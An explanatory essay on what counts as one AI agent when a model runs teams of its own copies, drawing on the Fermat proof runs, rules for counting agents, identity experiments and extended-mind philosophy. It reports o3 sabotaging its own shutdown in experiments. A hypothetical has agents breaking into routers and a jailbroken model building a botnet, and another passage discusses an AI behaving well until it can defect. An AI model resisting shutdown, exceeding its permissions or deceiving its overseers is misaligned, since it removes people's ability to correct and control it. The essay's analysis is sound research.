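# What counts as one AI agent when a model directs copies of itself

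## Models, scaffolds, instances and teams of copies

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task by repeatedly planning, acting through software tools and observing the results. Most general-purpose agents in 2026 are built around a large language model. Many copies of the same model can run at once, and recent models can manage such copies themselves, dividing a job among hundreds of them and combining the results. So when a developer reports that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, it matters whether the testers tried one copy with few tools, one copy with very good tools, or a large team of copies.

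### A proof by 1,000 agents

In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment in which all the parts are easy to see. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The theorem is that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when the exponent n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and the agents' job was to formalize the proof by rewriting it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This is laborious because the Lean version must include every step that a human author skips as obvious.

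All 1,000 agents ran on the same *weights*, the numbers that training fixes and that define a model. Weights are a file that someone can copy, steal or release to the public, but the file does nothing until a computer runs it. Even then, a language model only takes in text and produces more text. To act, it needs a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Martin and colleagues call this software a "harness". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, uses "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the software that adds the tools and memory. That distinction doesn't matter in the Fermat case, so "scaffold" can cover both.

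Each agent's scaffold ran in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine with no internet access. The sandbox held a command line, a file editor, the Lean tools and Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The model's weights were outside the sandbox. To get an agent's next step, the scaffold sent a request through a gateway to Anthropic's model service and received the model's answer the same way.

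An *instance* is one running copy of a model with its own *context*, meaning the text available to it. A server can run many instances from a single loaded set of weights, so the copies don't need separate files, and their contexts distinguish them.

One instance was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The experimenters told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, which makes it an *orchestrator*. They told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to check with it if a task was unclear, which makes them *subagents*. The whole group is a *team of copies*, which many writers call a "swarm". The agents had to organise themselves beyond this hierarchy. They claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in a shared database, and collected the proofs in a shared code repository, where an automatic grader checked each one.

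The experimenters gave the team a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones leading to it), the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof, and 47 lemmas, or auxiliary results, from an earlier formalization. The milestones were a substantial help, since choosing the right intermediate statements is a large part of planning a long proof. The scaffold also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained, each encouraging it to keep going. Martin and colleagues call this a toy experiment and point out that work on a proof is easy to split up.

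### The earlier run

Anthropic had formalized the same theorem once before, in a run that began on 7 August 2026 and that the company published in September.

| | August run | November experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens (chunks of text, often a word or part of one) | about 6 billion | one-third as many, about 2 billion |
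| Length of proof | 13 million lines | one-seventh of that, a little under 2 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform built for formalizing mathematics | general-purpose database and code repository |
| Steering during the run | occasional instructions from a researcher | automatic reminders |

Prove2Me did much of the organising in August. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped to build it, describes the platform's core as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and any other agent could ask which unproved pieces were ready to work on. People gave little direction by comparison. Tianyi Peng, one of the platform's designers, occasionally gave instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's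 Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

The model, the size of the team, the platform and the starting material all changed between the two runs in the table, so we can't tell from it how much the bigger team, or any other change, contributed.

The August project provides a more telling comparison. Anthropic reports that several attempts failed before the agents moved to the Prove2Me platform. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. After the move, they finished. Anthropic credits the change of platform and mentions no change of model. The comparison is imperfect because material from the failed attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. Still, anyone who had tested Claude just before the switch would have concluded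 that it could not formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, though it did so within weeks.

Evaluators use *elicitation* to mean the effort to bring out the most a model can do, whether by prompting, tools, scaffolds, further training or more computation. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test measured and what the same weights can do with better elicitation.

By November a newer model managed without Prove2Me, though the ready-made milestones must have helped. The agents used database tables to do some of the bookkeeping that the platform had done in August, such as tracking who was working on what. The division of labour between weights and scaffold is therefore not fixed, since an ability that needs special software with one model may need only ordinary tools with the next.

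Computing resources limited the size of the team. When all the agents shared a single machine, Martin and colleagues had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processor capacity ran out. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine removed that limit, and going from 100 agents to 1,000 required no retraining.

### What the copies share

The copies in such a team have the same weights, usually the same tools, and perhaps the same prompt. They share context, tasks or memory only to the extent that the scaffold passes text between them.

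The August timeline shows that a result completed in one place does not automatically enter other agents' contexts. Proving an important theorem of Mazur's had been an aim of the whole fifth day's work. The platform marked the theorem as proved at about 9:40 that evening, and three agents learned this from its status there between 9:43:05 and 9:43:30.

The copies also disagreed, although they were instances of one model with the same training. On the third day, one agent found a mistake in another's reasoning about modular functions, and the second agent checked the point and dropped its planned route. A day later, an agent reviewed another's estimate that a lemma would take a few days and saw that the proof depended on a result that the project had rated as months of work. A shared database reduces the separation between instances but does not remove it, because an instance can use only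 the notes it has looked up.

Context is also limited in size, which is one reason for using subagents. *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani's essay on programming with several agents, describes how a single agent working on a large body of code loses important details as the conversation grows. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series, gives that model's limits as 1 million tokens of input and 128,000 of output. The November team's 2 billion output tokens come to about 2 million per agent. If Fable 5.2 has similar limits, the average agent could not have held all of its own output in context at once, let alone the output of the other 999.

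The *inference budget* is the computation that someone spends on running a model for a task, usually counted in tokens or dollars. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives list prices of $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens. At those prices, the November team's output would cost about $80,000, and its input would add to that. A state or a large criminal group could easily afford this, though it is a lot to spend on one query.

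More than one company has reported running teams this large. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026), relays Anthropic's account of a run in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and delivered a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest...* (2026) describes an earlier, larger run in September, in which 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on a hard mathematical problem.

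### What has crossed the threshold?

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do, typically a set of scored tasks. A *run* is one attempt at a task, and testers normally treat runs as independent. The *unit of evaluation* is the thing whose ability or behaviour testers take the score to measure. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework or a law calls for stronger safeguards.

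Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for example, depend on what help a model could give. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

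Both names in that title refer to the same set of weights. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic tested Mythos for the weapons judgement and then decided which safeguards Fable should have. A *scaffolded system* is a model together with its scaffold, tools and permissions, run as one agent. Many such systems can use the same weights.

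The task could be more dangerous than Fermat's Last Theorem. If no single instance of a model came near the CB-2 threshold, but 1,000 instances with a database and 60 well-chosen milestones could design a new weapon, what would have crossed the threshold?

One answer is that the agent is the weights. Every member of the team runs on them, and the November experiment suggests that a thief who had the file could assemble the rest from fairly ordinary parts. The drawback is that a model's status then depends on what the best-equipped user might build around it, including things nobody has built yet, and no finite set of tests can quite settle that.

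The scaffolded system is a more concrete candidate, because the ability appears only with the right software and permissions. But its boundary is hard to define. If an agent's tools include a command to start other instances, testing that agent with all its tools already tests the team.

Or perhaps only the team has crossed the threshold, since only the team can do the task. Reid and colleagues' concerns include populations of agents that acquire "collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses". 凤凰网 makes a similar point from a business perspective, arguing that if "1,000 subagents" is replaced with "1,000 subordinates", the description fits an organisation better than a model. But teams vary in size and arrangement, so a verdict on 1,000 copies with one lead may not apply to 3,000 copies with ten.

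"Cannot" is also ambiguous. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours put in 28,700 agent-hours, which would take one instance a little over three years without a break. An instance that could finish the job in three years and one that could never finish it would both fail a one-day test. If a threshold specifies neither time nor budget, it is unclear which of them counts as lacking the capability.

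### Three separate questions

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one. The first is what counts as one agent, and rival ways of counting give anything from one agent to 1,000 for the Fermat team. The second is what an evaluation should test, which depends on which arrangement of models and software gives testers the best evidence of what people will later be able to do, or of how the AI will behave. The third is what a rule should bind, which depends on what a developer or a government can identify, watch and restrict, and on who can answer for it when something goes wrong.

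The answers can differ. Someone might consider every helper an agent, but test the whole team because customers will run teams, and write the rule for the weights because a thief would take that file. Someone else might consider the team a single agent, but test one instance because testing 1,000 is too expensive, and have the rule cap the number of instances a customer may start. Both positions are coherent, though either could be unwise. It would be a mistake to infer one answer from another, for instance to conclude that nobody needs to test a team because it is not really an agent.

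Developers already use more than one unit, sometimes within a single document. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) applies its verdict on weapons to the model, which the company treats as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Its evidence on AI research includes Anthropic's internal measures, which show no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development that it could attribute to AI. That pace depends on how many instances staff run, in which scaffolds, and how well they manage them, so the measure also covers teams of copies.

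## Ways to count AI agents

The Fermat team involved one model, one company and one job. Most real deployments will be messier. The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030.

A user taps "Yes" when the Claude app offers to speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent, Claude 6.1-Agent, starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult an analysis service that runs on GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents examines the router and nearby access points, while Alexa, which manages the home, coordinates with the rest. Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, which some AI got into with default passwords. Claude investigates and finds that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced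 mapping service with AIs of its own. Something that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routes. Nobody admits to running that agent, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

To count how many AI agents took part, we need a rule for deciding whether two actions came from the same agent. There are at least seven candidate rules.

### Weights, instances and personas

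Under the weights rule, two actions belong to one agent if exactly the same weights produced them. This suits questions about model theft and about flaws that come from training. If training leaves a model with a tendency to write insecure code, every copy has that tendency, so a developer who finds it in one copy should worry about them all. The rule does badly when a landlord and a tenant each ask a Claude agent to negotiate the rent, because it implies that one agent is bargaining with itself. Taken literally, it also implies that a developer who adjusts a few weights has made a new agent, so a looser version counts all models descended from one original training run as one agent.

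Under the instance rule, two actions belong to the same agent only if a single running copy, with a single context, produced both. The rule separates the landlord's agent from the tenant's, and it fits the case in which one Fermat agent caught another's mistake. It works less well for long tasks, because when a context fills up, a scaffold often writes a summary and starts a new instance from it. A week's work could then involve dozens of agents, none of which did the whole job.

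Philosophers also disagree about what a single running copy is. Hardware is a poor guide because a service may process successive turns of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, while each chip works on many conversations at once (Beckmann and Butlin, *Where is the Mind?*, 2026). Beckmann and Butlin prefer to count *virtual instances*, each of which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to "conversation-based memory threads". A thread can survive a change of model, for example when a service passes a hard question from a quick model to a slower one. In that case Chalmers counts one conversational partner and Beckmann and Butlin count two. Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation to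 the next, which he considers too little to make a lasting individual.

Beckmann and Butlin base their reply on how the model processes text. For every token, the model computes and stores sets of numbers called keys and values, which represent its interpretation of that token in context, and it uses them in later steps. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small open model, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). Some of the information in these links looks like a plan. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which came out as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the plan, because one model can't use another's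 keys and values, and it might well end the line with "habit".

This is a good answer to Birch, and it shows that a lot is lost when the model changes. It is less clear whether the loss ends an agent. Beckmann and Butlin grant that brain surgery could conceivably do something similar to a person, and that it is debatable whether the person would survive it.

Under a third rule, two actions belong to one agent if they express the same *persona*, a stable set of dispositions that amounts to broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Some users believe they have drawn a hidden, conscious being out of a chatbot, a being Chalmers calls "Aura". If such a user loses the account, starts again with the same model and coaxes it back into the same character, it seems natural to say the user has, to some extent, recovered Aura, and the persona rule explains why.

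There is some evidence that personas correspond to something inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin took an Aura conversation with the model Qwen 3 32B and, without changing the text, shifted the stored keys and values by about 15% along the direction that marks ordinary assistant behaviour. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. Every time, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one called itself a "language model". So in this model the character depended partly on stored internal states, not just the transcript. They describe the result as preliminary, and it comes from one model and one conversation.

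The persona rule has two versions. On the instance-persona view, a new mind begins whenever the character changes within a conversation. On the model-persona view, all instances of a model playing the same character make up one mind. An odd result of this second view is that if one user tells an Aura instance that an event happened, and another user tells a second instance that it didn't, a single mind believes both. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. The view also works only if personas have fairly sharp boundaries, which researchers have not established.

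The persona rule may identify which character is acting without determining how many agents have that character. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) treats recognising an AI's character as something people can do without reidentifying an individual. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) similarly separates which self is present from how many times it is realised, so two systems could have the same self and still be two candidates for moral concern. On this reading, we need another rule to count the agents.

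### Goals, owners, memory and choices

Arbel and colleagues count agents by their goals. They define an agent as an entity, or a collection of entities, that acts to bring about a relatively coherent set of goals. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are content as long as *either* of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. Only a penalty that falls on both twins will work, so the law should treat them as one agent.

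It is hard to find out what an AI's goals are. Its copies are allies if its goal is for users to get help, but rivals if its goal is to be the one that helps them, and the two cases may look the same from outside. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt asked it to allow "the machine", instead of "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt added that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models' self-interest extends to their copies, but the models could also have been reacting to the more dramatic wording.

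The owner rule is much easier to apply. Two actions belong to one agent if the same person or organisation controls both, or answers for both. Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human "thin identity", and use "thick identity" for the harder task of telling the AIs themselves apart. If a company's fifty badly supervised agents harm its customers, the customers mainly need to know whom to sue, and the number of agents hardly matters. The rule is less useful when an agent acts against its owner's wishes. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage, where a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart responsible would be incomplete. The owner and the controller can also be different people, as when a criminal hijacks somebody else's agent.

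Under the memory rule, two actions belong to one agent if the processes behind them can read and write the same store of information. This works well for the week-long job that passes through dozens of instances, since the instances use the notes to continue the project. But the rule would also count all Wikipedia editors as one agent, and it would do the same for the 1,000 Fermat agents, although they learned of each other's results only by looking them up.

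Finally, one could count agents by correlations between choices. Two actions belong to the same agent if either is good evidence of the other, even after accounting for the circumstances. Suppose ten copies of a model review a change to a program and all approve it. If they tend to miss the same errors, ten approvals are only slightly better evidence than one that the change is sound. However, correlation comes in degrees and varies with the question. Two copies might agree on every sum but disagree about the best title for a poem. Models from rival companies can also make correlated mistakes if they trained on similar text.

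### How many agents were on the home network?

| Rule | Agents in the story | What the count depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | 3 to 6, perhaps more | Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen are certain; Alexa, MeshBoost and the mystery build may have weights of their own |
| Same instance | more than 20 | 18 Claudes, plus an unstated number of others |
| Same persona | about 5 | Claude, GPT, Qwen, Alexa and MeshBoost, if all of them stayed in character |
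| Same goal | 1 or more | 1 if everything served the aim of faster internet; more if MeshBoost or the mystery agent had another aim |
| Same owner or controller | 3 or 4 | the user, the GPT-7 service, MeshBoost and perhaps an unknown person behind the mystery build |
| Shared memory | 3 to more than 20 | whether the agents in the home kept common notes |
| Correlated choices | unknown | the 18 Claudes may well count as one; the others would need testing |

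Better records would narrow some of these ranges. Server logs might show which weights the mystery build used and who was paying for it. But we could not determine from any log which row to use, and the choice matters. In one version of the story that Arbel and colleagues consider, a criminal has jailbroken a single GPT-7 instance and told it to build a botnet. It starts fifteen Qwen agents, and they lay a trap for an innocent Claude. An investigator would want to count by goals, which puts the GPT-7 instance and its fifteen helpers on one side and Claude on the other. Counting by weights would group the jailbroken instance with every law-abiding copy of GPT-7.

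### Where models draw the line themselves

An AI's idea of what it is could affect its behaviour. A system that identified with its weights might resist retraining but not mind the end of a conversation. One that identified with the conversation might accept retraining but resist the conversation's end, and one that identified with a whole family of models might welcome its successor. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of models it retires, partly to reduce the risk that models will act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that the promise can reduce this risk only if the weights are the right unit.

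An AI's self can be defined as the instance, the weights or the persona without contradiction. People rarely face this choice about themselves because a person's body, memories and character normally stay together. But a developer can copy an AI's character without its memories, or erase its memories and keep everything else.

*Models differ in identity propensities* reports two experiments on which of these boundaries models prefer. In the first, the experimenters gave each model a system prompt describing its identity, then told it they might replace this with one of seven listed identities. The model gave its reasons, then rated each switch from −2 to +2. The identities were listed in random order, without names. The experiment covered fifteen models from six companies, with ten trials for each starting identity.

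| Identity on offer | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The weights | +0.59 |
| The weights, in different words | +0.58 |
| The character | +0.58 |
| A professional role | −0.02 |
| Membership of a research programme | −0.81 |
| A list of rules for behaviour | −0.96 |
| The weights, with built-in contradictions | −1.72 |

The close match between the two wordings suggests that the models responded to the meaning of the descriptions. The experimenters also kept length and style roughly constant, so neither is likely to explain the low scores.

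The second experiment used 13 models and six coherent identities: the instance, the weights, the collective of all running instances, the lineage of successive versions, the character, and the scaffolded system. It also used a minimal prompt that gave only the model's name and called it an AI assistant. Models with the minimal prompt preferred to switch 84% of the time, and 11 of the 13 liked the character identity best. When models had one of the six fuller identities, their top choice was to keep it 75% to 96% of the time, averaged across models. One exception was GPT-5.2, which never chose to remain a collective.

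This supports the claim that several boundaries are workable, and it suggests that developers have some freedom to choose between them. It isn't strong evidence about which boundary is correct, because companies train their models to talk about themselves in particular ways, and a rating on a form may not predict what a model would do to protect itself. A follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, extended the experiments and found that models can stably prefer an incoherent identity even when they could switch to a coherent one. The effect was weaker, but still present, in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that a model may be attached to an identity largely because it was in the system prompt.

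### Branching, merging and replacement

Each rule so far applies to a fixed set of candidates, but software can copy, combine and replace those candidates during a task.

Suppose an instance has been working on a contract for three hours when its scaffold copies it, along with its context, and the two copies go on to work on different clauses. If each copy is the same agent as the original, then they must be the same agent as each other, yet from the next word onward each has information the other lacks. It would be strange to say that the original ended when it was copied, since it lost nothing, and arbitrary to call one of the copies the original. The philosopher David Lewis, writing about imaginary people who split in two, proposed that there were two people all along and that they shared a past. On that view, the number of agents at work now depends on whether somebody copies the instance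 later.

Practical questions depend on the answer. If the original had permission to spend $100, may the copies spend $100 each, or $100 between them?

Something close to branching happens in ordinary use. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually runs the transcript through the model again, which rebuilds the stored keys and values almost exactly. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether this creates a new virtual instance or continues the old one after an interruption. If it continues the old one, and the operator leaves the first server running as well, then one instance is writing two different replies.

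Merging agents is harder than branching them. A scaffold can paste two transcripts into one context, but the model then computes new internal states for the combined text, so the result is more like a newcomer reading two diaries than two agents becoming one. Usually, a subagent just sends the orchestrator a short report and stops, and anything it learned but left out of the report is lost. An agent has then ended under the instance rule, but the number of agents hasn't changed under the owner rule.

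Arbel and colleagues illustrate replacement with an agent that starts as Claude 6.1 and over time receives updated weights, a modified system prompt and new context, like the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every plank. Under the weights rule, this agent ends at the first weight update. Under the persona rule, it ends once its character has changed enough, which has no exact date, and under the owner rule it continues until it is sold.

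### A corporation that AIs run

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal device, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", that is supposed to make these puzzles matter less without solving them. Humans would own each A-corp and have to disclose their ownership, but AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Any AI with the A-corp's secret cryptographic key could act for it and give other AIs tokens for limited purposes. In the wifi story, the lead Claude might let one copy inspect the network settings but not change them, let another spend up to $100, and let GPT-7 only read. Banks and other businesses would check each token against a public registry. Anything an AI did with a valid token would count as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp could not plead that a subagent had exceeded its instructions.

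This handles thin identity fairly directly, because investigators could trace a token to the key and then to a human owner. Owners would normally lose no more than their stake, as shareholders do, though courts could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding. The token system also resolves the question about the $100, since a limit can apply to the A-corp's account no matter how many copies draw on it.

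The bolder claim is that A-corps would grow into agents with coherent goals. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. An AI that shared its key with another whose goals differed could lose everything, so it would give broad powers only to AIs it had good reason to trust, perhaps including its own copies. A-corps whose AIs misplaced that trust would run out of money to pay for the computation they run on. The survivors would be those whose members worked toward the same goals. A fine would then deter the whole group, and a court would not need to know how many AIs it contained.

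Arbel and colleagues argue that their scheme doesn't require software to have desires or fears. It needs only systems that change course when costs change, and current agents already do that. That seems right, but the scheme also needs agents with lasting goals. An agent whose only goal is to finish tonight's task has little reason to care about next year's fine. The money at stake is also ultimately the owner's. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner might withdraw all the assets and wind up the A-corp, although they suggest that owners might find it worthwhile to let well-performing AIs use some of the assets for their own goals.

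A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop behaving well, and that an A-corp would help it collect the resources to reach that point. The article replies that the law can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns, that a legal route to wealth makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a rogue. These checks might restrain an AI that wants steady access to resources, but they give little protection against one that waits until nobody can punish it. Selection has a similar weakness, because it works by letting badly run A-corps fail, and some failures could be catastrophic. The article lists one-shot catastrophes among the objections it will address, but it has no section on them.

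Arbel and colleagues also consider the fear that A-corps would gradually take over the economy. They reply that the gains from automation will go to somebody in any case, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

Some AIs would stay outside the system. The article acknowledges that voluntary registration would not be enough, partly because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had a chance to check its credentials. It therefore proposes that the law require AI agents to register and businesses to check them. But tokens leave a trail only where somebody checks them. In the wifi story, the offence was entering other people's routers with default passwords, and a router that accepts a default password would not also check for a token. The scheme would make it easier to trace what the agents bought and signed than to trace the break-in.

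### Does the purpose fix the boundary?

There may be no single correct rule for counting AI agents. *Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) proposes four levels of analysis for counting models, partly by analogy with software. An office might have two web browser products, five versions, 80 installations and 300 open windows, and any of these numbers could answer the question of how many browsers it has. Similarly, Pando, a stand of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks growing from one root system. A timber merchant would count the trunks, but a geneticist would count one organism.

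AI debate is a good test of this view. Debate is a proposed method of supervision in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and a developer could use the same model for all three roles. If the developer wants to know whether training has left a flaw in the model, the useful count is one, because all three will have the flaw. If the developer wants to know whether each debater will expose the other's mistakes, the useful count depends on the rewards in training. Debaters that each gain only when the other loses are two parties, but if both are rewarded for long and entertaining debates, they have a common interest and are in effect one party.

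So the purpose largely, but not entirely, determines how many parties there are. It makes rewards the relevant criterion, but whether there are two parties or one depends on the rewards the developer actually gave. Similarly, a court can choose to deter wrongdoing, but it has no say in whether a penalty on Anna will deter Betty.

The view that the right count depends on our purpose has difficulty with AI welfare. Suppose that AI systems can suffer, and that a company does something cruel to 1,000 instances of one model. Whether it has harmed one being or 1,000 surely doesn't depend on why anybody is counting. Nor can we just choose the count that best protects welfare, because we would first have to know how many beings there are to protect. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single solution may prove clearly correct, and that language models might host more than one kind of mind. Even if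 that is true, the number of victims wouldn't depend on which count is convenient for us. The objection doesn't apply if no AI system can be harmed, but nobody currently knows whether any can.

Capability tests don't depend on settling that question, and the purpose view works reasonably well for them. It doesn't let developers choose whichever unit makes a product look safest. If a developer wants to predict what customers will do with teams of 1,000 copies but tests one copy with a few tools, it has chosen the wrong unit for its purpose, even though there are many ways to count agents.

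## The extended mind and group agency

Even after choosing a purpose, a tester has to decide where the system under test ends. An agent's notes, its search engine and the helpers it starts could each be part of the system or part of its environment. Philosophers have argued about the same boundary in people since Clark and Chalmers claimed in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include things outside the body. Other philosophers ask when a group of agents is itself an agent. A team of copies might be an extended agent, a group agent, both or neither, and this affects how to test it.

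### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time needed to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Now imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. The argument has four steps:

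1. When the implant turns a shape, the turning is part of the player's thinking.
2. The button does the same work for the player as the implant.
3. The remaining difference is that the button's work happens outside the head, and to assume that this matters would beg the question.
4. So when the player uses the button to think, the turning on the screen is part of the player's thinking too.

Philosophers call the rule behind this argument the *parity principle*. Under this principle, something outside the head is part of the thinking if it does a job that we would readily count as thinking when done inside the head.

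The second half of the argument, which the philosopher Gertler considers more contentious, concerns beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed the museum was there even before she recalled it, just as we hold most of our beliefs without thinking about them. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and goes to 53rd Street.

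Clark and Chalmers argue that a piece of stored information counts as a belief because it is available when needed and guides action. Otto's note does both, so he too believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. Saying that he believed only that the address was in the notebook would add an extra step to every explanation of what he does, and nobody explains Inga's behaviour by citing her beliefs about her memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down "51st Street" by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. If the notes are beliefs, two people with identical brains believe different things.

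Not every notebook qualifies. Otto's has four features that make the case convincing:

- **Reliance.** He rarely acts on a matter covered by the notebook without consulting it.
- **Availability.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Endorsement.** He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- **Past endorsement.** The information is there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time.

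Clark and Chalmers are unsure about their fourth criterion for belief, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, since people might pick up beliefs subliminally. They treat the other three criteria as matters of degree, so in some cases there is no definite answer about whether something counts as a belief.

### A memory file, a search tool and a subagent

We can apply these conditions to AI agents without deciding whether an AI has beliefs, by asking what plays the role for an agent that the notebook plays for Otto. Three common candidates are a memory file that the agent updates and its scaffold loads into every new session, a web search tool, and a subagent that does one job and stops.

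| Condition | Memory file | Search tool | Subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | passes | usually fails, because the agent often answers without searching | passes only if the orchestrator delegates that kind of work as a matter of course |
| Availability | passes | partly passes, because the right page may be hard to find | passes while the scaffold lets the orchestrator start one |
| Endorsement | usually passes | should fail | depends on whether the orchestrator checks the work |
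| Past endorsement | passes for the agent's own notes | fails | fails, because its findings are new |

The memory file meets Clark and Chalmers's criteria, but the search tool doesn't, just as they expected the internet not to for most people. The short-lived subagent mostly fails, but a longer-lived one might pass. Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner in a very interdependent couple could hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter at a favourite restaurant could hold a regular customer's beliefs about the best dishes. A subagent that kept a project's records for months, and whose answers the orchestrator always accepted, would be in a similar position.

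Because the memory file passes, its contents matter when testing an agent. Suppose two customers run the same model in their refunds departments. One agent's file allows it to refund up to $50 without asking, and the other's allows up to $5,000. These agents are like Otto and Twin Otto, and testing the model with an empty file tests neither of them.

The endorsement condition is less suitable for this purpose. Developers want agents to be suspicious of web pages, where attackers can hide instructions, and to check what subagents report. The more carefully an agent checks them, the less the tool or subagent counts as part of it. Yet careful checking may make the whole system more capable. In the November Fermat run, the lead could build on helpers' proofs without having to trust the helpers, because an automatic grader had checked the proofs. A tester who left out the helpers because they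 failed the endorsement condition would miss most of what the team could do.

### Three objections

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing being *coupled* to something with being *constituted* by it. The heart and kidneys are closely coupled, but the kidneys don't pump blood. Similarly, Otto's notebook may affect his thinking without any of the thinking taking place in it. Adams and Aizawa illustrate the confusion with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

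Clark replies that the pencil doesn't think, but neither does a single neuron. He asks instead whether the larger system thinks, and whether the pencil or the neuron carries out part of that thinking. This answers the joke, but we still need a way to distinguish a part of the system from an input to it. Adams and Aizawa propose that real thoughts have *non-derived content*, meaning they are about things without anybody having to interpret them. The words in Otto's notebook have meaning only because English speakers gave them one. In reply, Clark imagines a Martian whose brain stores pictures of pages of text and recalls them on demand. We would surely call that memory, although the stored words get their meaning from convention.

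O'Regan argues in a doctoral thesis that non-derived content can't settle whether outside things constitute thought or merely enable it, and that the debate has stagnated as a result. The criterion is even less helpful with language models, because philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a model has non-derived content. If nothing does, the criterion excludes the weights along with the notebook, and a tester can't use it to draw a line between them.

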